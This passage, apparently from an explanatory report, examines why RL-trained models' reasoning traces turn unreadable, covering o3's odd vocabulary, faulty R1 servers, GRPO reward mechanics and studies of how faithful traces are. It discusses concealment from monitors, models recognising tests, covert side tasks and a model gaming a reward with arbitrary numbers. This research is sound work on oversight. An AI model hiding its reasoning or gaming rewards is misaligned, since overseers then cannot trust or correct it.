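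METR, which evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but attributed it to Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation. METR took this for a mistake. OpenAI thinks it may not be one, because the model in the metagaming study used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and used it more often than "OpenAI". In some tests the rate reached 0.35 uses per thousand tokens. Most uses had some connection to deception, evaluation or alignment, but the model also applied the name to mine safety and to something called "PharmaQualityBot", apparently while recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

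The show notes for *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Schoen, report that words such as "craft", "vantage", "gloom" and "marinade" became much more common in o3's reasoning during capabilities training, and that they increased faster on GPQA than on tests related to alignment. Their meanings kept shifting with the context, so a reader can't learn them as they could a word whose meaning had changed only once. Schoen's best guess is that the words resemble the notes people write for themselves, and he doesn't think the model is trying to hide anything. He also points out that when a key word has several possible meanings, a skeptic can always read a suspicious passage as confusion.

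Some odd phrases in traces come from the researchers' prompts. One test prompt contains the phrase "layer deployment", a typing error by Schoen, which has appeared in traces ever since. A reader who saw only the trace might mistake it for the model's private jargon.

### Loops and rows of dots

In its worst passages, o3 repeats the same few words many times. In one trace from the anti-scheming paper, it repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each before writing "Ok I'm going insane" and then "Let's step back". The reasoning then continues in fairly clear English. The published versions replace most of the repetition with a note in brackets, so they look more coherent than the originals.

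nostalgebraist set off several such loops by accident. The prompt gave o3 a phrase made of eight of its favourite words, beginning "marinade parted illusions overshadow", and told it to keep thinking until it had found the meaning. The model tried the first letters, the lengths of the words and synonyms. It then suggested that the phrase was nonsense, and immediately wrote a run of the same words fourteen times in a row before it moved on to a simple cipher. Nowhere did the trace connect the phrase under study with the text it had just produced.

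This is some evidence against a private language, since a speaker of one should be able to recognise it. It isn't conclusive, because a model may handle text in a prompt differently from text it writes as reasoning, and people often can't explain habits that serve them well. The loops are harder to defend as efficient, since at most they provide extra forward passes, as filler tokens do. The traces OpenAI released from a version of o3 that predates its safety training contain far fewer of these loops.

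GPT-5 kept much of the vocabulary. METR's report on the model includes excerpts with "marinade" and "illusions", and its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has more examples. The GPT-5 excerpts also have new oddities. Some have a stray pair of quotation marks where a word should be, and others contain long rows of dots. A reader who examined the dots for 1a3orn's discussion found that nearly every block had exactly sixteen, although METR had cut some of them for brevity. Since the number hardly varied, the model can't have been using the dots in a block to count anything. Sixteen dots may also be a single token, in which case only a run of blocks would give the model much extra room to compute.

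A reader commenting on *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that two later traces, from GPT-5.2, contain none of the famous words, though their style still resembles o3's. The traces appear in a paper on how well models control their reasoning, and two are too few to tell whether the words had become less common.

### Clipped shorthand in Claude Fable 5

Until the summer of 2026, people usually cited Anthropic's Claude models as an exception because their reasoning traces were readable. After Claude Fable 5 returned to service on July 1, following a 19-day suspension under US export controls, a Reddit user called No-Head-Royal gave it a difficult problem from the programming contest site Codeforces.

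机器之心's *Fable 5解题解到破防，一句“啊啊啊”刷屏了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites the user's own post for what happened next. On the first problem, 2237H, the model hit the limit on how long it could think. The user switched to an easier one, 2239D, and the web page filled with fragmented text instead of a neat solution. The screenshots include "DATA DATA DATA. GO.", "GRRR", "GAAAH", "PHEW" and "I'M DROWNING — EMPIRICS!!!" The post quickly attracted nearly 1,600 upvotes. One person who shared it on X wrote that the model seemed to have invented a private language. Another compared the text to the diary of a brilliant but sleep-deprived doctoral student.

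The diary comparison is better supported. *太蠢，不配用Claude Fable 5？* (2026), from 爱范儿, another Chinese outlet, analyses the screenshots line by line and identifies an attempt to solve a problem about limited capacity on a network. The text mixes English with graph theory, variable names and pseudocode, such as the condition "used[i] ≤ m-2". The growls and other exclamations come at sensible points. "GRRR" appears after the model notes that "commitments are retroactive", meaning that a choice made now changes the constraints on earlier stretches of the path. Then come "RESOLUTION" and a new way of counting. "GAAAH" accompanies a decision to stop theorising and test the idea by writing a fast program and comparing its results with those of a slow one that is certain to be right. "PHEW" follows a bound that seems to work, and soon after, "VIOLATION?!" marks a case that might break it.

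A competitive programmer could follow much of this text, but most other people could follow very little. It is closer to the drafts and ungrammatical English of the prompting experiments than to o3's "illusions". *The unintelligibility is ours* reports that DeepSeek V3.2 also clips its sentences in long traces. But the capitals and growls use tokens without adding any mathematics, so even here the style isn't purely economical.

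The screenshots come from one user, and the model had been working under a limit on its reasoning, so they can't establish how common this style is. An AI-written summary published by Belshaw (2026) suggests that it has appeared elsewhere. According to the summary, Anthropic saw both Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 sometimes use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis in long reinforcement learning attempts, then switch back to normal language when they responded to people. The switch matters for the question of efficiency because it means the models could still write ordinary English but wrote differently when the text was only for their own use.

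Later system cards contain more about whether traces are informative than about whether they are readable. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 ranks it near the top of the models the company has tested, both at controlling what its reasoning text contains and at carrying out side tasks in secret. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports the fall in monitorability described earlier. A model could score badly on these measures while writing perfect English, because a readable trace can still leave out what matters.

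### Random strings and faulty servers

For a while, the best evidence that unreadable traces were widespread came from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Its author, who posts online as Jozdien, gave science questions to 14 models and had GPT-4o score the traces for illegibility. The average illegibility score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for Alibaba's QwQ. One of R1's traces contained the line "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The paper describes Claude models as notably more legible.

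This looked wrong to nostalgebraist, who had used R1 extensively and almost always found its traces fluent. R1 is an open model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Jozdien had used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several companies running such models, and some of those companies set them up badly. A faulty setup can make a model lapse into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text that looks like tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. It can appear in the final answer as well as in the trace.

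nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 experiment with Jozdien's code and changed only the company that ran the model, from Targon to Novita. R1 again answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options.

| | Targon (original run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
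| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With Novita, no trace scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were merely repetitive or heavy with chemical notation. Jozdien's paper had reported that 29.4 percent of R1's traces scored above 7, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data.

Judging by accuracy, Targon's version of R1 is more likely to have been faulty than Novita's. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least readable, R1 got 78 percent of its answers wrong with Targon and 48 percent wrong with Novita. Compression could have made Novita's version the faulty one, since Jozdien recalled that the providers with readable traces ran R1 with its weights rounded to save memory. But Targon and Novita both appear to have used the same 8-bit format.

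These numbers show where the gibberish came from, but not whether it was useful. A faulty server damages the whole computation, so R1 would probably have done worse on one even if its trace had been readable.

Jozdien called the repeat "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien also reported that GPT-4o had sometimes given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was only hard to follow. The QwQ results may depend less on the provider, though Jozdien wasn't confident of that. The repeat didn't cover R1-Zero, so that model's score of 4.59 is now doubtful too, and the remaining evidence that its reasoning is hard to read is DeepSeek's own description. Badly configured outside servers can't explain o3's unreadable traces, because OpenAI has never released the model's weights.

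### What outsiders get to read

Almost everything known about the traces of leading commercial models comes from a small and unusual sample. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* (McCanna, 2026) reports that a search for Claude's reasoning in the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool found an encrypted signature about 600 characters long and no readable text. The product displays a summary of the reasoning, and access to the full version requires an enterprise agreement. Because summaries are normally written in clean prose, users of such products can't tell from them whether the full trace is readable.

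The remaining sources are excerpts chosen by the developers, reports by evaluators with special access, and leaks. The Cognitive Revolution podcast refers listeners to a site of traces that researchers extracted from commercial models with a trick that no longer works. The amount of text is another obstacle. In one cybersecurity test, a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos wrote about 100 million tokens of reasoning in a single attempt, so a thousand-token excerpt would be only 1/100,000 of the trace.

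People usually choose which excerpts to publish for a reason, such as illustrating deception, and strange text spreads further than dull text. 1a3orn argued at first that the public was seeing perhaps the weirdest one in a thousand of OpenAI's traces. A reader replied with the rates for "overshadow" and "Redwood", which were measured over large sets of traces and so can't result from picking a few odd ones. In the same discussion, Schoen said that the anti-scheming paper almost always paired its selected examples with random ones. 1a3orn conceded that the odd words were very common, but still objected that the passages people read are selected, and that "overshadow" scattered through a primary school arithmetic problem might look much more like filler than it does in a story about deception.

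The objection is reasonable. Word counts show that o3 used "overshadow" very often, but our impression of how it used the word is based on a few dozen passages, mostly from tests designed to provoke deception.

### Whether o3 is typical

Schoen and nostalgebraist have debated what o3 implies for other models. Schoen argues that training on outcomes produces semantic drift by default, though he expects that easy remedies exist. He doesn't claim that the result is a new language. His evidence includes o3's changing vocabulary, R1-Zero's poor readability, and a remark in Meta's report on its Code World Model (quoted under 1a3orn's typology) that gibberish can increase late in reinforcement learning.

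Schoen discounts most models with readable traces because nobody outside the companies that trained them knows what shaped those traces. For example, Anthropic accidentally let its reinforcement learning graders see several models' reasoning in some attempts. It has also trained newer models on traces from older ones. He thinks readable traces from such models should make people suspect that training pushed the traces toward readability.

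nostalgebraist considers o3 the outlier. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, nostalgebraist lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several others as much closer to ordinary English, and notes that some of them are more capable than o3 or probably received more reinforcement learning. If that training reliably led to text like o3's, some other company should have arrived there by following a simple recipe and not worrying about readability. On this view, readability depends on accidental details, especially on how the model already reasons when reinforcement learning begins. Reports about individual models do conflict, however. Jozdien had named Grok 4 among the models with unreadable traces.

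nostalgebraist also objects to the structure of Schoen's argument. If an unreadable model confirms the theory and a readable one only shows that its developer must have intervened, then no trace could ever count against it. Schoen replies that his critics have the same problem, since they explain away each unreadable model as a flaw in one company's training.

1a3orn adds that o3, GPT-5 and their successors shouldn't count as separate cases, because OpenAI may have trained the later models partly on the earlier ones' traces, which would pass the vocabulary on. This is a guess about OpenAI's methods, but words as peculiar as "marinade" reappear in later models. Models that drifted independently probably wouldn't arrive at the same word, so some kind of inheritance is likely.

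Both sides think that the repetitive loops do nothing useful, and neither believes that o3 invented a new language. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist is right that o3 is extreme. Apart from the faulty R1 runs, no other company's model is known to write anything like it. But o3 may still be an extreme case of something common. Only a few models come with a reasonably clear account of how their developers treated the trace, and of these, R1-Zero mixed languages and o3 changed how it used words, even before its safety training.

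Claude Fable 5 appeared after most of this exchange and does not fully support either position. nostalgebraist had written that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as hard to read as o3. Fable 5's leaked text is still easier to follow than o3's, but it is much less tidy than the English of earlier Claude models, even though Anthropic had trained some of those models' successors on their traces. To settle the argument, a developer would have to publish random samples from several points in training and a full record of everything that rewarded or altered the wording.

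## How outcome-only reward could produce unreadable text

Training with an outcome-only reward can make strange wording more common, even though the reward doesn't favour it. This can happen because of what a single training step does to the words in a trace.

### One score for every token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and other developers use variants of it. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, the model answers the same question several times and a program gives each attempt a reward r. Training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

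advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed attempt has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

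Training then changes the network's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. When only the outcome earns a reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. If a successful trace contains both a useful step and an irrelevant word, the tokens of both get +1.73.

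Developers could score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek decided against using neural networks to judge R1-Zero's reasoning because models tend to learn to exploit the flaws in such judges. R1-Zero's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, so a single right or wrong answer could determine whether training made tens of thousands of tokens more or less likely.

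### What happens to a phrase that does nothing

Suppose a nonsense phrase appears in one of the eight attempts and has no effect on the answer. The attempt has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, which gives the phrase +1.73, and a three-in-four chance of failing, which gives it −0.58. The average push is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.

In any particular batch, however, the push is never zero. Its typical size is 1, so after 100 batches the total would typically be about 10 in either direction. A phrase that has become rare appears in few attempts, so it gets few further pushes. Chance can nearly eliminate a phrase or make it common. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when it happens to genes.

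Now suppose that success depends on checking a calculation, and the phrase happens to follow the check in both successful attempts but also appears in one failed attempt. The pushes add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.89, so the phrase becomes more likely even though it did not help.

This alone doesn't mean that useless phrases will keep spreading. In other batches, the model will check its calculation without writing the phrase and succeed just as often. Reinforcing those attempts makes the phrase less likely to follow a check, and with unlimited samples the two effects would cancel. But real batches are small. If checks are rare at first and the phrase happens to accompany the first few, training reinforces the two together, and soon few attempts contain a check without the phrase. Chance determines which phrases spread this way, so we expect separately trained models to pick up different ones.

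If a phrase raised an attempt's chance of success from a quarter to a half, its average push in this example would be about +0.6. After 100 batches, the total would be about 60, far more than luck usually produces. So if a better way of writing exists and the model sometimes produces it by chance, training should make it more common.

### Six explanations for odd words

In an October 2025 typology, 1a3orn sets out six explanations for strange traces, which can be true together.

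The first possibility is that the model develops a new and better language for reasoning. Words gradually take on meanings that make the reasoning more compact or more effective, and attempts that use them succeed more often. If so, removing the odd words should greatly reduce accuracy.

The accident just described is enough to produce a spandrel. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. Removing spandrel words should make little or no difference to the model's performance.

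Odd words might also refresh the context. After pages of failed attempts, a model tends to produce more of the same. A long stretch of filler separates those attempts from the next one, which may help the model try a different approach. If so, removing the filler should hurt performance somewhat, or at least lower the chance that one of several attempts succeeds. Adele Lopez suggests in a comment that a particular token might also switch a model into a mode of working, much as she sometimes chants "math math math" to herself to get into the right frame of mind.

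1a3orn lists deliberate concealment for completeness but finds it implausible, because training could teach concealment only if it responded to what the trace contains, and outcome-only reward doesn't. Concealment is also hard to reconcile with o3's odd words, which were more common on science questions than in alignment tests, where concealment would have been more useful.

Drift is random change in how a model uses phrases that neither help nor harm its performance. 1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation, because penalizing odd language seems to reduce performance somewhat.

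Finally, two habits that each work well alone may conflict, as when a distracted person making breakfast puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. People can keep most such mix-ups out of what they say, but a model's mix-ups can only appear in the tokens it writes.

1a3orn predicts the effect of removing the words only for the first three explanations. The last three entries in the middle column below are inferences from how each explanation works.

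| Explanation | Effect of deleting the odd words | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | Large loss of accuracy | Word frequencies follow the usual pattern of human languages |
| Spandrel | Little or no loss | The words have unusually little influence on other tokens |
| Context refresh | Some loss | The words come in large blocks, and are rarer when a model can use tools |
| Concealment | Large loss if the words carry hidden reasoning, little if they only distract the reader | The words are more common when people may be watching |
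| Drift | Some loss if the words still have a meaning | Penalising the words costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Little or no loss | The words appear on unusual questions and don't increase much during training |

A deletion experiment therefore can't distinguish a better language from drift. If "scoreboard" has come to mean a grader, deleting it damages the sentence just as deleting "grader" would. A better test is to replace the odd words with plain English. Once the model has adapted to the new wording, the English version should need more tokens or produce more mistakes if the odd words form a better language, but not if they are the result of drift.

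Another problem, which Jozdien raises in a comment, is that a model may do worse without its usual words simply because the text looks unfamiliar. Jozdien, supported by Schoen, also suggests that a spandrel could be slightly useful, since each extra token gives the model another forward pass. They would expect removing the words to lower accuracy slightly. A small drop could therefore mean that the words are a spandrel, with or without a side benefit, or just that the text is unfamiliar.

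The cause of unreadable text may also change during training. 1a3orn imagines words that begin as spandrels (by-products of training with no function), become more common because they happen to refresh the context, and eventually become part of the reasoning.

### Reasoning left over from training

Caleb Biddulph has a related account, which he calls vestigial reasoning. He had expected reinforcement learning to make every token in a trace useful, but changed his mind after seeing traces whose reasoning the models didn't seem to need.

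His main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian by chance and writes an ordinary-looking justification about income or credit. Training reinforces both the decision and the justification. Over time, the model may learn to recognise Canadians within a single forward pass. Mentioning nationality in the trace then no longer earns extra reward, but neither does dropping the justification, so the justification stays.

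Andy Arditi tested this by making the trained model answer without writing a trace. Most of its answers were still right, and Biddulph attributes the slight drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

The leftover text in the loan example is fluent English. The same process could preserve nonsense, but only if the nonsense first appeared in successful attempts. Biddulph doesn't attribute all strange text to this process. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, he compares o3's vocabulary to language drift.

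Biddulph thinks a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, because useless text would then lower the model's reward. He still advises against one, since it would also reward the model for fitting more hidden meaning into fewer words.

### The penalty for departing from the starting model

GRPO originally included a penalty that grows as the model's text becomes less like that of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. This should keep the wording close to human text, but DeepSeek's settings made the penalty weak.

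For R1-Zero, DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by 0.001. When a trace has become more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty pulls its probability back down with a strength of at most 0.001, on the same scale as the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. This pull is steady, while the random pushes on a useless phrase partly cancel, so the pull could eventually outweigh them. But each training step used 32 questions, so a phrase that appeared in one attempt per question would occur 12,800 times in 400 steps. Over those steps, the pushes would typically add up to about 113 in one direction or the other, and the pull to no more than 13.

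Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model it was training, so the penalty no longer counted habits the model had already picked up. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so this happened about 25 times. The calculation is rough because it treats the pushes as independent and assumes that every question gets both right and wrong answers, but it suggests that the penalty slowed drift without tying the model to English.

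Meta dropped the penalty altogether for its Code World Model. Dr. GRPO, a revised version of the method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), also omits it.

Even a strong penalty would push a model to produce text that resembles the earlier model's rather than text that makes sense. One of 1a3orn's readers describes a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after landing, because this keeps its behaviour close to the untrained controller's. A language model could likewise add text whose only purpose is to resemble the earlier model's.

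### How length affects which words survive

A length penalty lowers the reward for an attempt that contains useless text, but its effect depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose again that two of eight attempts succeed, and that one of the two loses 0.1 of its reward for a long block of nonsense. The penalized attempt still has an advantage of +1.61, compared with +1.85 for the clean one, so training makes the nonsense more likely.

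If all eight attempts succeed and one contains the nonsense, the seven clean ones get +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. A deduction of 0.001 would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up even tiny differences. In this form of GRPO, a length penalty is therefore very effective against useless text on problems the model always solves, but much less effective on hard ones. Versions that don't divide by the standard deviation lack this effect.

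A length penalty can also make traces terser and harder to read. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. According to *The unintelligibility is ours*, the model's shorthand often saves no tokens, even though its clipped sentences look like the beginning of a compressed language. 1a3orn thinks the model is imitating the hurried notes people write.

A spelling mistake in one trace supports this. The model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, so a person typing Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from human text.

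The original GRPO also divides the push from each attempt by the number of tokens in it, which has an accidental effect on length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this favours short correct answers, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly, and long wrong answers, because each of their tokens is penalised less.

Dividing by length can help useless text survive. Suppose a phrase appears in one successful attempt of 1,000 tokens and three failed attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Without the division, the pushes cancel: 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 0. With it, the phrase gets +0.00173 from the success and a total of −0.00017 from the three failures, so it becomes more common. A model that rambles when it is stuck would produce this pattern. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained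 with GRPO's length division, its wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, where pushes from right and wrong attempts generally balance. In GSPO, a variant, right attempts come to dominate and answers keep getting shorter. Several newer methods avoid the problem. For example, DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by length at all.

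### What the model reads before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes, so the model's starting style matters a lot. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing of languages to its base model, which was trained on large amounts of English and Chinese. Random sampling can also produce odd text that training could reinforce. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek found that sampling tokens more randomly led to incoherent text, so it reduced the randomness.

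Many models are now also midtrained on traces from earlier models, which can pass on odd habits. 1a3orn argues that this stage largely determines the style of a trace. One commenter asked why developers don't filter out the odd traces first, and suggested that there may be no clean set left if almost every trace contains some strange words. 1a3orn guesses that developers filter lightly because they are wary of doing more.

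Midtraining can also make traces more readable. For R1, DeepSeek took thousands of R1-Zero's traces, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had another model rewrite them. In a later round, it discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

Midtraining can also undo a useless habit that reward has left in place. Meta trained its Code World Model in several rounds, each time using good attempts from a version that had been through reinforcement learning to train the starting model for the next round. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on the model, notes that this selection reduced faults that reinforcement learning had failed to eliminate, such as frequent editing mistakes. This shows that a bad habit can survive an outcome-only reward, although editing mistakes are a different problem from strange words.

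According to Schoen, o3's extreme repetition came largely from safety training applied directly to the wording of its traces. If so, the repeated "illusions" and "disclaim" are poor evidence about the effects of outcome-only reward. The changes in "watchers" and "scoreboard" are better evidence because OpenAI observed them before safety training began.

### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

Meta's report contains one of the few direct observations of how gibberish changes during reinforcement learning. Gibberish declined at first because attempts containing it usually received lower rewards. It could increase later, when some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them. This was a particular problem on software engineering tasks, where the model reads and edits a program's files and runs tests.

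There is plenty of room for useless text in these tasks. An attempt could include 128 rounds of action and feedback and fill a context of about 131,000 tokens, with one reward at the end. Meta's version of GRPO had no penalty for departing from the starting model. It also removed the division by length, so the bias from that division can't explain the increase.

To stop the gibberish, Meta discarded every attempt that contained a token that was both rare and very unlikely at that point in the text. A token counted as rare if its number in the vocabulary was above 100,000, which covers roughly the rarest fifth. It counted as very unlikely if its probability was below about one in 950,000, around a seventh of its chance in a purely random choice from all 128,256 tokens. The filter stopped the gibberish from increasing, and it worked better than detectors that used only a token's probability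 and position.

The model itself assigned some of the gibberish tokens a probability of less than one in a million. This suggests that the gibberish wasn't a language the model had learned, since a fluent speaker finds the next word of a familiar language fairly predictable. Meta thinks that gibberish arises when the model is very uncertain and gives rare tokens too much weight. Such text could still help by chance, for example by refreshing the context. Meta doesn't report how common the gibberish was or how removing it from a trace affected accuracy.

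The filter would have missed most of what makes o3's traces strange. "Overshadow" and "illusions" are ordinary words, and o3 used them so often that it must have assigned them quite high probabilities.

### Whether outcome-only reward makes traces useful

Useless text would be less of a worry if outcome-only reward reliably made models depend on what they write. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using two measures before and after training.

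The first, causal importance, measures whether the answer depends on the trace. Yu and colleagues cut a trace off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the answer it had originally given. If p_k is this probability after k tokens and the full trace has T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start of the trace as at the end.

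The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scored 1 if both replies matched and 0 if they didn't.

Yu and colleagues call sufficiency a permissive measure, since a trace can score well with steps missing. It can also be too strict. "Transpose the matrix, then reverse each row" is clear to anyone who has the matrix, but it scores badly because the other model doesn't see the question and so can't carry it out.

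The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 40 kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, matrix operations, geometry and word sorting. For each kind, Yu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, sampling eight attempts per question and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller gains.

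Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without any written reasoning, so they trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer directly. They found that the trace had lost its content mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct version did about 5 points better on average than the version that reasoned. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the version that reasoned did 18 points better.

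Most of the empty traces are in good English. On the mini sudokus, the model writes that it will deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gives its answer without deducing anything. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B, which Yu and colleagues trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions. The placeholder satisfied the required format and had no effect on the reward, so training did not push the model to replace it.

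Traces improved when the problems were harder. On the hardest level of a set of competition math problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Sufficiency also generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, most tasks ended with low scores for both causal importance and sufficiency. All these models are very small by current standards, and each was trained on one kind of puzzle at a time. A leading model that works for hours on a hard problem probably depends much more on its trace.

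High scores don't guarantee sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues present a trace from the end of the mathematics training as an example of the improvement. The task is to find the area of a region that is a square, but the trace describes a triangle with the wrong corners. The triangle's area happens to be 4.5, the same as the square's.

### Two ways to make the trace matter

On these tasks, traces that scored well before training tended to score well afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits nostalgebraist's view that readability depends largely on how a model already reasons when reinforcement learning begins.

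The first remedy is to improve that starting point. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had fallen close to zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write clear solutions, as if for a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Solutions to imitate | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
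|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a large difference. Accuracy levelled off at around 30 percent without examples and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. Some of that gain may come from the methods in o3-mini's solutions rather than from more meaningful traces. Still, the original model's empty traces weren't the best that reinforcement learning could produce, since accuracy was higher once the model knew how to work through the problems in writing.

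The second remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

A weight of 1 worked best for both. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome-only reward. On tasks the original model almost never solved, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it gave the model no new information about how to solve them.

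A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter measure that removes restatements of the question. The scores still improved. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their vocabulary became less varied.

Some of the new text was no more meaningful than the old. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that turn a string of ones and zeros into an alternating pattern. A model trained with the causal importance reward wrote out two lists of unexplained three-digit numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. A string would need more than a thousand digits to require that many swaps. Apparently, a model can earn a reward for making its answer depend on the trace by writing down arbitrary numbers and then using them.

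Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by length and by the standard deviation, on five of the tasks. The traces were just as uninformative as before, so those divisions can't be the main reason for the empty traces. Dr. GRPO still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

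## Measurements that test whether odd text is compressed thought

If odd text is a more efficient language than plain English, it should carry more information per token and let a model solve the same problems in fewer tokens, and removing it should lower the model's accuracy. There is some evidence on each prediction, but most of it comes from traces that people can still read.

### Information per token

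One informal experiment tested the first prediction by counting how often each token appears. If token i makes up a share p_i of a text, the entropy of the text's token frequencies is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

measured in bits per token. Entropy is high when a text uses many different tokens about equally often. A trace of eight different tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The trace "check check check check sum sum 47 36" also has eight tokens, but half of them are "check" and a quarter are "sum", so its entropy is only ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

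The experiment compared a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason with reinforcement learning to one trained only to follow instructions. Both received the same questions, and the second was prompted to write out its thoughts before answering. The reasoning model's traces had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token, equivalent to choosing among about 40 percent fewer equally likely tokens. Traces from the larger Qwen3-8B also had markedly lower entropy than ordinary answers, prompted traces or text from the base model. If training had packed more information into each token, we would expect entropy to rise.

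The experiment's author rightly calls this weak evidence. Token frequencies ignore token order, so they give only an upper bound on the information a text carries. The text "yes no yes no yes no" scores 1 bit per token, but once the pattern is clear, each new word is predictable and adds almost no information. A model that had memorised the Bible could also produce text with high entropy by reciting it, even though it could predict every token. One trace could therefore score 0.7 bits lower than another and still convey more.

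The comparison text may also have high entropy for reasons unrelated to compression. Text written for users contains varied adjectives and other decoration, and reinforcement learning may remove this before it starts to compress the reasoning. In that case, entropy would fall early in training and rise later. Checking this would require many saved versions of a model from a single training run, and the author could not find a public set. Reasoning traces also repeat the same numbers and names as the model checks them, which lowers entropy whether or not each new step is dense.

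High entropy doesn't prove that text is useful, because random strings have very high entropy. Each gibberish token that Meta filtered out while training its Code World Model had a probability below about one in 950,000, so it counts as at least about 20 bits of information, although it probably contributed nothing to the reasoning. The odd words in o3's traces convey less information because o3 repeats a few of them so often. If a word becomes 60,000 times as common, each use conveys about 16 bits less (log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9). An ideal code would use every word in its vocabulary equally often.

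The Qwen traces are mostly ordinary English, so the experiment tests whether reinforcement learning compresses language in general. It doesn't show how much information a phrase like "vantage illusions parted" carries.

### Token counts in DeepSeek's shorthand

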